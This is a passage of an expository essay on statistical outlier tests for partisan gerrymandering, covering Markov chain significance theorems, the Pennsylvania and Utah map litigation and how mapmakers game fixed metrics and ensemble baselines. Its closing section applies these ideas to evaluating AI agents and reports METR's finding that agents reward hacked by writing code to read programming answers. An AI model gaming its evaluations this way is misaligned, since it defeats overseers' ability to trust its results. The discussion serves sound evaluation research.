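A map is a peak if it is more biased than all of its neighbors, so two neighboring maps can't both be peaks. A reversible chain moves from peaks to their neighbors as often as it moves back, so peaks can't make up nearly all of its maps. The longer the walk, the fewer maps can remain the most biased on it.

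The proof is easiest to follow when the starting map is strictly more biased than every other map on its walk. Let *q*(M) be the chance that this happens on a *k*-step walk from map M, and let *q* be the average of *q*(M) over the stationary distribution.

1. Start at a random map from the stationary distribution, take *k* steps, and look at the map M at any position along the walk. Because the chain is reversible, the steps before M, read backward, are also an ordinary random walk from M. So M is the starting point of two independent walks, whose lengths add up to *k*.
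2. Neither of these walks is longer than *k*, so M is the most biased map on each of them with probability at least *q*(M), and on both with probability at least *q*(M)².
3. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average. So the map at any given position is the most biased on the whole walk with probability at least *q*².
4. There are *k* + 1 positions, and at most one of them can hold the single most biased map. Therefore (*k* + 1)*q*² ≤ 1, and *q* is at most 1/√(*k* + 1).

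The full theorem also allows for rivals, meaning other maps that are at least as biased. A map with at most five rivals on each of the two shorter walks can have up to ten on the whole walk, and this doubling produces the 2 under the square root.

The p-value bound needs the square root because the suspect map is always at the start of the walk, and the ends of a random walk are more likely to be extreme than the middle. If the map were instead picked at random from a million, its chance of being the most biased would be one in a million, and the p-value could simply be ε. Chikina and colleagues give the example of a walker who starts at a random whole number in an enormous range and moves up or down by 1 at each coin flip. The starting number is the lowest of the walk if the first step is up and the walker never returns to it. Over *k* steps, the chance of this is about 1/√(2π*k*), or about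 1 in 2,500 for a million steps. A p-value of one in a million would therefore understate the false-alarm rate by a factor of about 400. The theorem's bound for the same walk is about 1 in 700, so no proof could improve it by more than a constant factor.

The theorem can also reveal when a chain has not mixed. Once a chain has mixed, further steps shouldn't push the label steadily in one direction. If they do, the test gives a p-value for the drift.

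### Two walks, or many

A simple way to remove the square root is to put the suspect map at a random position in the walk instead of at the beginning. The statisticians Besag and Clifford published this method in 1989, though Chikina and colleagues didn't know of it when they published their own test. In Besag and Clifford's serial test, the analyst picks a random whole number from 0 to *k*, takes that many steps from the suspect map, then goes back to it and takes the rest of the *k* steps in a second, independent walk. The two walks, joined at the suspect map, form a single *k*-step walk. If the suspect map came from the stationary distribution, it is equally likely to be at any position in this walk. At most a share ε of the positions can hold ε-outliers, so the p-value is ε.

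Their parallel test suits an analyst with many computers. The analyst first runs a walk from the suspect map to a second map, the hub, then runs many separate walks of the same length from the hub and compares the suspect map only with the last map of each. Because the chain is reversible, the suspect map is as likely as any of these maps to be the end of a walk from the hub, so the p-value is again ε. Howes (2023), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests*, points out that the result still depends on the hub. If the walks are short, two analysts who reach different hubs can get different p-values, however many walks they run. Both p-values are valid in the sense that false alarms are rare, but either may be far from the map's true rank among all maps.

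Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019) wanted a bound nearly as good as the serial test's without using walks of random length, which are hard to explain to a judge. In *Separating Effect from Significance in Markov Chain Tests*, they proved that if the analyst takes two walks of *k* steps each from the suspect map and pools the results, the p-value is at most 2ε.

They also used this result to build a test that answers a slightly different question. Every map has some probability of being an ε-outlier on a fresh *k*-step walk. One could call this probability its fragility. A map is an (ε, α)-outlier if its fragility is in the top share α of all maps, weighted by the stationary distribution. This is a fixed property of the map and doesn't depend on how any particular walk turns out. The analyst runs *m* independent walks and counts how many of them flag the map. If the map is not an (ε, α)-outlier,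 the probability that all *m* flag it is at most

(2ε/α)^(m/2)

Suppose the map has fragility *f* but is not an (ε, α)-outlier. Then at least a share α of all maps have fragility *f* or more, and each of these is an ε-outlier on both of two separate walks with probability at least *f*². A random map would therefore be an ε-outlier on both walks with probability at least α*f*². By the result for two walks, this probability is at most 2ε, so *f* is at most √(2ε/α). With ε = 0.00001 and α = 0.001, that bound is about 0.14. The probability that such a map is an ε-outlier on all of eight separate walks is at most the eighth power of the bound, or about 1.6 in ten million.

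| Test | Walks from the suspect map | Bound on *p* | With ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | One of *k* steps | √(2ε) | 0.0045 |
| Besag and Clifford's serial test | Two of random length, *k* steps in total | ε | 0.00001 |
| Two equal walks | Two of *k* steps each | 2ε | 0.00002 |
| (ε, α)-outlier test | *m* of *k* steps each, all flagging the map | (2ε/α)^(m/2) | 0.00000016 (α = 0.001, *m* = 8) |

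The last row supports a different claim from the other three, so it isn't simply the strongest test. The first three tests reject the hypothesis that the map was a random draw, while the last rejects the hypothesis that the map is outside the most fragile 0.1 percent. Its advantage is that it separates how unusual the map is (α) from how sure the analyst can be (*p*), and extra walks make the analyst surer. In the first two tests, repeating the walk until one gives a good result only produces false alarms. An analyst could similarly be tempted to run the walks first and then pick the ε and α that look most impressive. Chikina and colleagues suggest a fixed rule, such as always using the largest ε from any of the *m* walks.

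A further gain is possible where the law splits a state into independent parts. North Carolina's courts require mapmakers to group counties into clusters and draw each cluster's districts separately. The state senate map has 29 clusters. An analyst can walk through each cluster separately and combine the results. For example, a thousand maps for each of three clusters make a billion combined maps from about 3,000 steps. Besag and Clifford's bound of ε also holds for the combined set.

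*Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026), the newest variant, keeps the parallel test's walks but replaces the rank with a ratio, the suspect's label divided by the average label of the whole set, including the suspect. If the suspect were an ordinary member of the set, this ratio would average 1, so a ratio of 40 or more would occur at most one time in 40. That is a weak result next to the p-values above, but e-values are meant for analysts who decide when to stop after looking at the results, and p-values give no general guarantee in that case.

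### A trillion changes to Pennsylvania's map

Chikina and colleagues tried their original test on Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map, under which Republicans won 13 of the 18 seats in 2012 with slightly less than half the vote. Their chain was a flip walk on about 9,000 precincts, adjusted so that every legal map had equal weight. Districts had to be connected and free of holes, and their populations had to differ by less than 2 percent. Even after 2^40 steps (about 1.1 trillion), several districts were still in roughly their original positions, so the walk could not have served as a sample for a global test.

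The researchers also had to limit how contorted the districts in the chain could be. They tried four versions of the limit, each of which the real map met by a small margin. One, for instance, allowed the total length of the district borders to be at most about 3 percent more than on the real map. They were therefore comparing the real map with others that were about as contorted, which is generous to the mapmakers.

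They used two labels, both based on the Democratic share of the 2012 presidential vote in each district. One was the variance of these shares, which is high when a map packs Democrats into a few districts. The other was the median share minus the mean share. If Democrats average 50 percent across the districts but have only 45 percent in the middle-ranked one, they will struggle to win half the seats.

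| Limit on district shapes | *p*, variance | *p*, median minus mean |
|---|---|---|
| Total perimeter | 0.00025 | 0.000034 |
| Sum of the districts' irregularity scores | 0.000010 | 0.000034 |
| Sum of the squared scores | 0.000013 | 0.000037 |
| Score of the worst district | 0.00000081 | 0.00037 |

Their text gives the range as 0.00025 to 0.00000081, which leaves out the 0.00037 in their results table. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. In the run with the smallest p-value, none of the trillion other maps had a variance as high as the real map's. The bias also disappeared quickly. In three of the four runs, no map after the first 64 steps had as high a variance, and none after about the first two million had as bad a median.

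The same team found a similar pattern in a second state, Wisconsin. *An analysis of the Act 43 Wisconsin Assembly district map* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2018) used the efficiency gap, a measure of wasted votes, as the label. Three of its four runs preserved the counties that the real map had kept whole and froze the wards in that map's seven districts where minorities were the majority. The p-values ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0008.

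Pegden used the test as an expert witness for the Pennsylvania voters who challenged the 2011 map. In the expert report, *Pennsylvania's Congressional districting is an outlier* (2017), Pegden called a map gerrymandered only if it favored one party, if small random changes quickly reduced this bias, and if the overwhelming majority of alternative maps showed these two features less strongly. The walk checks the first two conditions, and the third then follows from the theorem. Pegden ran the test eight times, in some runs tightening the population limit to 1 percent, keeping together the counties that the real map had not divided, or freezing the majority-minority second district in case the Voting Rights Act required it. The p-values ranged from 0.00000058 to 0.000051 for median minus mean, and from 0.0000031 to 0.00025 for variance.

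Pegden argued that the state's political geography could not explain such a result. Geography can make most maps favor one party, but under the theorem it can't make most maps lose their bias after a few random changes. This argument holds for typical maps, but no human mapmaker picks a map at random from all the legal ones. A map carefully drawn to keep every city whole would also have features that random changes remove, and a label that responds to those features could flag it. The runs that protected counties and the second district are useful because they rule out two of the most likely innocent explanations. Others, such as keeping communities with shared interests together, are harder to build into a chain as constraints.

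Pennsylvania's supreme court threw out the map in January 2018 under the state constitution. Justice Todd noted in *League of Women Voters of Pennsylvania v. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2018) that Democrats had won the same five seats in three elections in a row, with 44.5 to 50.8 percent of the vote. The local test was one part of the evidence. Another expert, Jowei Chen, presented a global comparison with 1,000 computer-drawn maps. The real map had 13 Republican districts, and none of Chen's had more than ten. The trial judge found Chen's testimony credible.

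### Fragile is not the same as extreme

Wendy Cho, who also criticized Fifield's sampler, and Simon Rubinstein-Salzedo accepted the theorem and its proof but argued that a court could easily misunderstand the local test. They pointed out in *Understanding Significance Tests from a Non-Mixing Markov Chain for Partisan Gerrymandering Claims* that a map can be a local outlier and still have an ordinary amount of bias.

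Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo demonstrated this with 25 precincts in Florida, few enough to list every map. There are 117,688 ways to divide them into three connected districts, and 927 of these keep the populations within 10 percent of the ideal. They ran a flip walk of 10,000 steps from each of two starting maps. The first walk visited 486 of the 927 maps. It could never have reached some of the others, including the most partisan ones, because every route to them passed through a map that broke the population limit. A map with a partisan score of 0.16, near the top of what this walk could reach, would look like an extreme outlier on its own walk, although many legal maps elsewhere scored higher. The second walk only moved back and forth between two maps. If those two had been among the most partisan, the test would have missed both.

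A map can be either kind of outlier without being the other. Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo thought this mattered because Pegden had told the court that the map was "a gross outlier with respect to partisan bias" among all possible maps. A judge would probably take this to mean that few legal maps are as biased, when the test shows that few legal maps lose their bias so readily under small random changes. In Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo's view, the U.S. Supreme Court had asked how much partisanship is too much, and had never said that a "carefully crafted" map was the same thing as a gerrymander.

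Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2019) replied in *Understanding Our Markov Chain Significance Test* that the examples only show that their test differs from another class of tests, which they said their critics preferred. They agreed that the tests differ and said they had emphasized this from the start. Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo answered in *Rejoinder to "Understanding our Markov Chain Significance Test"* that they did not prefer any test over another and were not challenging this one as a test for gerrymandering. They said that judges decide what counts as a gerrymander and need to know exactly what the test measures.

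By the end, little mathematical disagreement remained. The 2017 paper says that nobody can tell from a local region whether a map is extreme overall, and that the method can't determine how many seats a typical map would give each party. Pegden's report also defines its terms, but its summary is easier to misread, and the critics were right to object to that. The critics' Florida example is less worrying for a real state, where thousands of precincts give a walk many more ways around an obstacle. The gap between the two kinds of outlier also closes as the walk gets longer. Chikina and colleagues proved that if a walk is long enough compared with the mixing time, a map in the most extreme share ε of all maps will almost certainly be a 2ε-outlier on that walk. But nobody knows the mixing time for a real state, so an analyst can't tell when a walk is long enough.

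In Pennsylvania, the global evidence supported the same conclusion. Chen had also calculated the difference between median and mean, which was one of Pegden's labels. It was 5.9 percentage points on the real map and at most 4 on the 500 maps that Chen drew using only traditional criteria. The 2011 map's bias was therefore both fragile and extreme. Extreme bias is evidence of the harm a map does. Testing for fragility is also useful because fragile bias is evidence that someone worked to produce it, and a global ensemble provides little evidence of that.

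### How many rigged maps the test catches

The theorems limit false alarms but don't establish the test's power. Clark and colleagues measured it by running the (ε, α)-outlier test on samples of North Carolina maps they had rigged. They used votes from the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections and rigged maps to favor each party.

The two methods of rigging a map both used recombination. In hill climbing, the chain always accepts a more biased map and sometimes accepts a less biased one, so that it doesn't get stuck. In short bursts, the chain takes five unbiased steps, then restarts from the most biased of the resulting maps. Both methods ran for 50,000 steps and produced extreme maps. For example, the efficiency gap reached 0.25, while its inventors had proposed 0.08 as the threshold for a gerrymander.

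For every combination of label, party and election, Clark and colleagues drew 100 of the rigged maps at random. They tested each map with the same label they had used to rig it, running 32 flip walks of 200,000 steps with ε = 0.001, α = 0.05 and a p-value threshold of 0.05. With these settings, the formula requires at least 16 of the 32 walks to flag a map.

| Label | What it measures | Power |
|---|---|---|
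| Partisan Gini | Difference between the parties' seat shares at equal vote shares, averaged over all vote shares | 0.98 |
| Efficiency gap | Difference in wasted votes | 0.76 |
| Mean-median | Median district's vote share minus the average | 0.62 |
| Safe seats | Number of districts a party is almost sure to win | 0.10 |
| Partisan bias | Seats beyond half that a party gets with half the vote | 0.005 |

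Of the choices of party, election year and label, only the label made a significant difference. The length of the walks mattered little until it fell to about 1,000 steps. Values of ε well below 0.001 greatly reduced the test's power, in many cases to almost nothing. The theorem limits false alarms to 5 percent, but on unbiased maps the test flagged only 2 percent with the efficiency gap and none with the other labels. The bound therefore seems stricter than it needs to be, which probably made the test miss some gerrymanders.

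These figures may understate how well the test would work against a real mapmaker. Clark and colleagues took their maps from the whole run, including the early part before the bias had peaked, so some may not have been very biased. Recombination also never adjusts a border precinct by precinct. A professional who does so would leave a map closer to a local peak, which is what the test detects. But the figures may also overstate the test's performance, because the researchers always knew which label to check and an expert in court may not.

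### Labels that rarely change

Safe seats and partisan bias probably did so badly because they can take only a few values. North Carolina had 13 districts, so a seat count must be a whole number from 0 to 13. Moving one precinct almost never changes who wins a district, so a walk can take thousands of steps before the count changes. The test counts all of these tied maps as at least as biased as the suspect map. In a walk of 200,000 steps with ε = 0.001, it flags the suspect map only if fewer than 200 maps match or exceed that map's bias. If the seat count stays the same for the first 5,000 steps, the walk can't flag the map, even if all the remaining maps are fairer.

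Clark and colleagues suggest this explanation, and Chikina and colleagues warned against seat counts for the same reason in 2017. But the explanation may be incomplete. Clark and colleagues' formula for the efficiency gap uses only a party's seat share and vote share, so the efficiency gap should also change mainly when a seat changes hands, yet its power was 0.76. If their software instead added up wasted votes district by district, small differences in turnout would give the label many more values.

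The global test doesn't have this problem because its maps differ enough for seat counts to vary. It can therefore use seats won, the label that courts find easiest to understand. For the local test, an analyst needs a label that responds to small changes. If anyone applied the local test to an AI agent's program, a pass-or-fail score would be the worst label to use.

Sensitivity alone doesn't make a statistic a good choice. Variance responds to nearly every precinct that changes districts, while the median in an 18-district state depends only on the two middle districts. But variance is a less direct sign of partisan intent, because it is also high on a map that packs both parties' voters and favors neither. In the Pennsylvania run that limited total perimeter, the walk kept reaching other maps with high variance, and the p-value was about seven times larger than with the median.

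The theorem allows any label, so an analyst could still try dozens and report only the worst result. To avoid suspicion of this, Chikina and colleagues chose variance, a standard statistic, and median minus mean, which researchers had used to study gerrymandering long before Pennsylvania drew the map.

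## Gaming the metric and the baseline

Clark and colleagues measured the local test's power on maps that a computer had rigged without regard to the test. Real mapmakers read statutes and court opinions, and once they know how a judge will examine their map, they can look for the most partisan one that still passes. This is easiest when the test is a single number with a fixed limit. If they also influence the rules for the comparison maps, they can change what counts as normal. A Utah court dealt with both problems in November 2025.

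### Scoring a map without an ensemble

Several formulas score a map from its district vote shares alone. One is the mean-median difference (the median district's vote share minus the average), which Pegden used in Pennsylvania. Another is partisan bias, which measures how far the weaker party's share of the seats would be from half if the statewide vote were tied. The formula simulates the tie by adding the same number of points to that party's vote share in every district.

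The efficiency gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all votes cast. Votes are wasted if they go to a losing candidate or to a winner beyond half of the district's total. The declination comes from a graph of a party's vote share in each district, with the districts sorted by that share. One line connects the middle of the party's losing districts to the 50 percent mark, and a second connects that mark to the middle of its winning districts. If the second line is much steeper than the first, the party loses narrowly and wins by huge margins, which is the usual result of packing and cracking.

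In a hypothetical state with four districts of equal turnout, Democrats have 36 percent of the vote. One map concentrates their voters, giving them 57, 31, 29 and 27 percent by district. Another spreads their voters out, giving them 44, 42, 30 and 28 percent.

| | Concentrated map | Spread-out map |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 1 | 0 |
| Mean-median difference | 6 points against Democrats | 0 |
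| Partisan bias | 25 points against Democrats | 0 |
| Efficiency gap | 3% in favor of Democrats | 22% against Democrats |
| Declination | 0 | Undefined |

The first two formulas give a perfect score to the spread-out map, which shuts Democrats out. Adding 14 points to the Democratic share in every district simulates a tied election. The spread-out map then has Democratic shares of 58, 56, 44 and 42 percent, so each party wins two seats. The concentrated map has 71, 45, 43 and 41 percent, so Democrats still win only one. The efficiency gap uses the votes actually cast, so it favors the concentrated map. The declination is undefined for the spread-out map because it requires each party to win at least one district.

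### Ten random steps at a time

Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024), in *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, used short bursts to find how much a mapmaker can win while keeping one of these scores within fixed limits. Short bursts is one of the two methods Clark and colleagues used to rig their maps.

1. Start with a legal map whose score is within the limits.
2. Take ten random recombination steps, allowing only maps that meet the population and contiguity rules and stay within the limits.
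3. Among the resulting maps, pick the one that gives the chosen party the most seats. If several tie, pick the latest.
4. Start the next burst from that map, and repeat until the run reaches 5,000 steps.

No single step favors either party, so all the bias comes from choosing where to restart. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a map that no single step improves. Short bursts can get past such a map because the ten steps may pass through worse maps on the way to a better one. Cannon and collaborators devised the method to find out how many majority-minority districts Louisiana's state house could have, and it did better than biased random walks.

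Ratliff and colleagues chose six states with different political geographies: Massachusetts, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Michigan, Texas and Oregon. For each state, they studied the congressional map and the maps for both legislative chambers, 18 maps in all, using votes from one past statewide election. They normally did ten runs for each party under each limit, and ten more with no limit. Instead of partisan bias, they included the GEO metric, which counts how many more districts a party could make competitive if neighboring districts traded plausible amounts of vote share.

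The 8 percent limit came from the inventors of the efficiency gap, who had used it as the line between presumably valid and invalid maps. The mean-median difference had the same limit because it has the same possible range as the efficiency gap, from −0.5 to 0.5. The declination and a ratio based on the GEO metric run from −1 to 1, so their limit was 16 percent.

The table shows the fewest and most Democratic seats the searches found on five of the maps. The lower numbers come from the searches for Republican seats.

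| Map (seats) | No limit | Mean-median | Efficiency gap | Declination | GEO ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Congress (36) | 2–16 | 2–16 | 6–13 | 5–13 | 5–13 |
| Michigan, Congress (13) | 1–10 | 1–10 | 5–8 | 5–8 | 3–8 |
| Pennsylvania, Congress (18) | 3–11 | 3–10 | 7–9 | 7–10 | 6–9 |
| Pennsylvania, state house (203) | 58–98 | 58–98 | 80–98 | 83–98 | 73–98 |
| Pennsylvania, state senate (50) | 9–27 | 9–27 | 19–27 | 20–27 | 17–27 |

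Limiting the mean-median difference reduced a party's maximum seat count on only one of the 18 maps, Pennsylvania's congressional map, and by just one seat. In the search for Democratic seats in Texas that ran without the limits, every map had a mean-median difference within them. Maps with a difference of about −0.003 gave Democrats from 8 to 16 seats.

The other three metrics restricted mapmakers in most places. In Texas, the limit on the efficiency gap cut the range of possible results from 14 seats to seven. But whoever drew the map could still decide the outcome in those seven seats and truthfully say that the map met the limit.

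No metric lowered the Democratic maximum in either of Pennsylvania's legislative chambers. For each chamber, Ratliff and colleagues found maps that each reached this maximum while meeting all four limits, so requiring a map to pass every metric wouldn't have lowered it either.

This result partly depends on what counts as an extreme map. Ratliff and colleagues meant one with the most seats their search could find. They used Pennsylvania's 2016 U.S. Senate votes, of which Democrats won just over 49 percent, so 98 of 203 state house seats is slightly less than a proportional share. An ensemble would probably still flag such a map, since the same votes gave Democrats only about a third of the congressional seats on neutral maps. Some people would call it a gerrymander, and others a fair correction for geography. The 27 of 50 state senate seats are harder to defend as a correction because they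 are more than a proportional share.

The searches may also have missed the true maximum, since in three cases a search with a limit found one more seat than the search without one. Some fixed limits are nearly impossible to meet. For congressional districts in Massachusetts and Oklahoma, 5,000 unbiased steps produced no map with an efficiency gap within 8 percent, so a law with that limit could have outlawed every ordinary map.

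People already treat these scores as targets. Examples in *Bounds and Bugs* (DeFord and Veomett, 2025) include a Princeton guide that told Michigan's redistricting commissioners to minimize the mean-median difference and the efficiency gap, and consultants to a Wisconsin court who wrote in 2024 that "0 bias is preferable." DeFord and Veomett also calculated which combinations of vote share and seat share are compatible with a perfect score. When turnout is equal in every district, these combinations are the same for partisan bias and the mean-median difference, so using both metrics provides little more protection than using one.

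Ratliff and colleagues conclude that nobody should set limits on a metric in advance, and they recommend using ensembles instead. Even with ensembles, they would drop the mean-median difference. They found that the other three metrics perform much like a simple count of seats.

A mapmaker can also aim at an ensemble's threshold by choosing the most favorable map within the middle 95 percent. But if the test measures seats, which are what the mapmaker wants, a map that passes can't win more seats than the top of that range. To win more and still pass, someone would have to change the ensemble.

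### Utah's gateway test

In 2018, Utah voters passed Proposition 4, which prohibits maps that "purposefully or unduly" favor a party. It also ranks the neutral criteria, with equal population and compliance with federal law first, then dividing as few cities and counties as possible, then compactness. The legislature repealed the proposition in 2020 and later passed a congressional map that divided Salt Lake County, where the state's Democrats are concentrated, among all four districts. In August 2025, Judge Dianna Gibson restored the proposition and struck down the map.

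On October 6, 2025, the legislature passed a replacement, Map C, along with a law, S.B. 1011, that specified how to test for partisan favoritism. *Ruling and Order* (Gibson, 2025) describes three parts.

1. Partisan bias must be exactly zero. With four districts, each party must therefore win two in the imaginary tied election.
2. The mean-median difference must be no more than 2 percent.
3. An analyst must compare the map with at least 4,000 others generated by sequential Monte Carlo. The label measures how far the partisan makeup of a map's districts is from that of a typical map, and the map fails if its label is higher than those of 95 percent of the ensemble. In some circumstances, the analyst must first remove every map that fails the partisan bias test from the ensemble.

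The plaintiffs, who included the League of Women Voters of Utah, argued that this effectively required a gerrymander. Gibson agreed that maps had to pass the partisan bias test and that the test was unsuitable for Utah. The scholars who developed the test had limited it to competitive states. In Utah, Republicans had won every statewide race in the law's index for 25 years, nearly always by more than 20 points. Democrats are too few and too concentrated to win two districts, so a map normally passes only if it spreads them across two districts and they lose both, as on the spread-out map above.

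Scholars already knew this effect as the "Utah paradox." Jonathan Katz, an authority on partisan bias who testified for the legislature, had conceded in a 2023 paper that Republican lawmakers in Utah would prefer this metric. The legislature didn't apply the test to the state's legislative maps, all of which would have failed it.

The plaintiffs' Map 2, one of two they proposed, passed the test with a Democratic district, but maps in the case's ensembles rarely did.

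### Four ensembles for one state

The plaintiffs' expert was Jowei Chen, who had also testified against Pennsylvania's 2011 map. The legislature relied on Michael Barber, a political scientist, and Sean Trende, an elections analyst who had drawn Map C. Trende also used an existing ensemble from the ALARM Project, a group of political scientists affiliated with Harvard. The last two columns show the share of maps with a Democratic-leaning district, before and after removing maps that fail the partisan bias test.

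| Ensemble | Maps | How its rules differed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 10,000 | Three county divisions, the fewest possible | 99.9% | 45% (5 of 11 maps) |
| Trende, "Base" set | 100,000 | Ignored the borders of several counties, including Salt Lake | 60% | 16% |
| Barber | 50,000 | Protected every county except Salt Lake | About 50% | 6.5% |
| ALARM | 6,000 | Followed the 2020 law instead of Proposition 4 | 45% | 4% |

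Removing the maps that failed the partisan bias test greatly reduced the share of maps with a Democratic district in every ensemble. Only 11 maps in Chen's ensemble passed. The test is calculated from votes, so filtering on it selects maps by their partisan results, even if the statute doesn't mention Democrats.

The column before the filter matters just as much for the general method. None of the experts gave the program a partisan target, yet a Democratic district appeared in nearly all of one expert's maps and in fewer than half of another's. Map C had no Democratic district. With seats as the label, only seven of Chen's maps also had none, which gives a p-value of about 0.0008 if the draws were independent. About half of Barber's maps had none, which gives a p-value of about 0.5.

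Most of the difference between Chen's and Barber's results seems to come from one county. Salt Lake County has too many people for a single district, so every legal map must divide it, but two pieces are enough. Barber programmed the sampler to avoid dividing counties but did not count Salt Lake County as one, so it was the only county the sampler could divide without penalty. As a result, 64 percent of Barber's maps divided it among four districts, and fewer than 2 percent kept it to two. Barber called this an intentional design choice and acknowledged knowing that the county had Utah's one large concentration of Democrats. The first expert report had said only that the algorithm minimized county splits.

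Trende's "Base" set had similar problems. Its maps most often had eight county divisions, and nearly half contained a disconnected district. These flaws consistently helped Republicans, because districts that ignore local boundaries tend to resemble the state as a whole. Four Republican districts appeared in 34.5 percent of the maps with no disconnected districts and in 75 percent of those where all four were disconnected. Trende also made a second, "Restricted" set with rules about mountains and waterways, and looked at partisan data while refining those rules. An analyst who can see how each new rule changes the result can stop adding rules when the result looks right, even without meaning to.

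Gibson also criticized Barber's ensemble for its duplicates. It contained only 14,668 different maps, and one appeared 113 times in a row. The criticism was only partly fair, because a valid sampler may return the same map many times. A reversible chain, for example, repeats the current map whenever it rejects a proposed move. But with so many repeats, the sample contained far fewer than 50,000 independent draws.

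Map C was extreme on every measure compared with Chen's maps. Its least Republican district was 56.1 percent Republican, a higher share than in 99.97 percent of Chen's maps, where the least Republican district was typically 42 to 46 percent Republican. Its vote shares were also more even across districts than in 99.96 percent of Chen's maps, which is a sign of cracking. Gibson described Map C as more Republican than over 99 percent of the maps expected from mapmakers who ignored politics.

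Chen then tested Map C against Trende's own maps after removing those that divided counties too often. Among maps with four or fewer county divisions, Map C's least Republican district fell outside the middle 95 percent. Among those with six or fewer, Map C failed the third part of S.B. 1011's test.

Chen's filter and S.B. 1011's filter both removed maps from an ensemble, and both changed its partisan makeup. The difference is that voters had put the rule about counties into law years earlier, and applying it doesn't require knowing how anyone voted. Chen used a different cutoff for each comparison, though, and a single cutoff fixed in advance would have been more convincing.

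### The legislature's case

The legislature's experts had a reasonable objection to Chen's baseline. Trende said Chen's maps were "too compact for what real people were thinking." A sampler that always achieves the minimum number of county divisions produces a narrow range of maps, and a human mapmaker with no partisan aim could easily draw one outside it. Barber also complained that Chen's algorithm kept producing a district in northern Salt Lake County. Chen replied that this followed from Utah's geography. Two cities in the south of the county cross into Utah County, so an algorithm that keeps cities whole tends to join the south of the county to Utah County and leave the north as a district.

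Gibson accepted Chen's answer because Proposition 4 requires mapmakers to follow its criteria "to the greatest extent practicable." That settles which baseline the law requires, but it doesn't show that a person who tried to follow the law would draw maps like Chen's.

The plaintiffs' Map 2 illustrates the problem. An expert made it by adjusting Map C to divide fewer cities and counties, without consulting partisan data. Much of its unusual shape came from Map C, and it still failed the third part of S.B. 1011's test against Chen's ensemble, though less badly than Map C did. Gibson still found, based on the other evidence, that Map 2 didn't favor either party.

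There was evidence of intent for Map C besides the ensemble. Trende had drawn it with precinct-level partisan data on the screen, though Trende called the data worthless because it was out of date. Trende gave the legislature at least ten maps, each with a sheet of its test results, and all of them passed the partisan bias test. The two committee chairs chose five to publish, leaving out the one hand-drawn map with a district in northern Salt Lake County. Three of the five came from ensembles, and Trende had changed one of those three. Even if a computer draws thousands of maps without a partisan aim, the person who chooses among them can still have one.

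Gibson blocked both S.B. 1011 and Map C with a preliminary injunction and adopted the plaintiffs' Map 1, a slightly adjusted map from Chen's ensemble. The plaintiffs could also have picked an unusually favorable map, but Map 1's least Republican district was about 43 percent Republican, which is ordinary for that ensemble.

Courts haven't tested the statistics in later rulings. In February 2026, the Utah Supreme Court dismissed the legislature's appeal of the August 2025 decision for lack of jurisdiction (KSL NewsRadio, 2026). Three days later, federal judges rejected a separate challenge based on the Constitution's Elections Clause (Bloomberg Government, *Utah Federal Court Denies Republican Suit to Block New House Map*, 2026). In early December, the state supreme court was considering whether a new law could move such cases to three-judge panels (KSL, *Utah Supreme Court justice who signed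 Proposition 4 repeal petition will stay*).

### When the votes changed

In the November 2026 election, Democrats won one of the four seats under Map 1. In *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat*, Schott (2026) applied the precinct results to the other maps and found that Democrats would have won two seats under Map C, by about 17 points each. On the 2021 map, they would have led in two districts by about 3 points. This assumes people would have voted the same way with different candidates and districts.

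The result gives some support to Trende's argument, which Gibson had rejected, that past statewide races were a poor guide because Democrats tend to do better in Utah's congressional elections. Christopher Warshaw, an expert for the plaintiffs, had replied that it was now Republicans who did better than expected. On each of the three maps, the average district margin is within one point of zero, so the parties must have been nearly level statewide unless turnout varied greatly between districts. This was close to the tied election that Gibson thought nobody could plausibly expect. Map C would have split the seats two and two, as the partisan bias test predicted.

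One election doesn't make the test a good gateway, because a map that gives a party no seats in ordinary years and half of them in an exceptional year is still unfavorable to that party most of the time. The result also doesn't change what Map C's makers could have expected in 2025, which is what matters for judging their intent. But it shows that an ensemble comparison depends on the votes used to label the maps as well as the rules for drawing them. All of Chen's percentages come from past elections, and with the 2026 votes Democrats would have won no fewer seats under Map C than under Map 1.

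### What a blind baseline can establish

Four years earlier, Chen had taken the other side in a dispute about baselines. In *The Race-Blind Future of Voting Rights* (2021), Chen and the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos asked what would happen if courts judged minority representation against maps drawn without regard to race. They generated ensembles of such maps for state legislatures. In most states, they found, the race-blind maps would have fewer districts where minority voters could elect their preferred candidates than the existing maps had.

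Moon Duchin and the law professor Douglas Spencer replied in *Models, Race, and the Law* (2021). They reported that the method for counting these districts could give totals anywhere from 34 to 51 for the same map of the Texas House, depending on settings that readers couldn't see. They also disputed the idea that a race-blind process provides a neutral standard for minority representation.

Any neutral baseline reflects where people live. If past discrimination influenced where they live, a race-blind ensemble carries its effects into the baseline. A map can then match the ensemble perfectly and still leave a minority with little chance of electing the candidates it prefers.

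The same limit applies to party. Chen's Utah ensemble is good evidence that the state's geography and Proposition 4's rules didn't produce Map C, but it gives no reason to think Utah's Democrats deserve one seat in four. A blind baseline is therefore better suited to showing that someone departed from the rules to gain an advantage than to showing that the rules themselves treat a group unfairly.

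Even for the first kind of claim, the baseline is only as neutral as the choices behind it. Whoever sets the constraints can shift the null distribution, even without using party data, as the treatment of Salt Lake County did. The best protection is to fix the constraints before anyone sees the labels, take them from a source that the suspected optimizer doesn't control, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. This will be harder when testing AI agents, because no statute supplies the constraints and a reference model may already have learned the exploit it is supposed to help detect.

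## Choosing comparison outputs for an AI agent

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a map sampler that ignores party would be a system with the same skills whose outputs the evaluator has never influenced. Nobody can build exactly that system, because the same reinforcement learning scores that improve a model's skills also teach it exploits. Several approximations are available, and each would test a different hypothesis.

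### From legal maps to honest solutions

A computer can check whether a districting map is legal, but no list of rules defines an honest solution to an agent's task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that wrote code to read the answers to programming problems, although the environment didn't contain them. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it might not be cheating. Since analysts have no rules to check each comparison output against, they have to rely on where the outputs come from.

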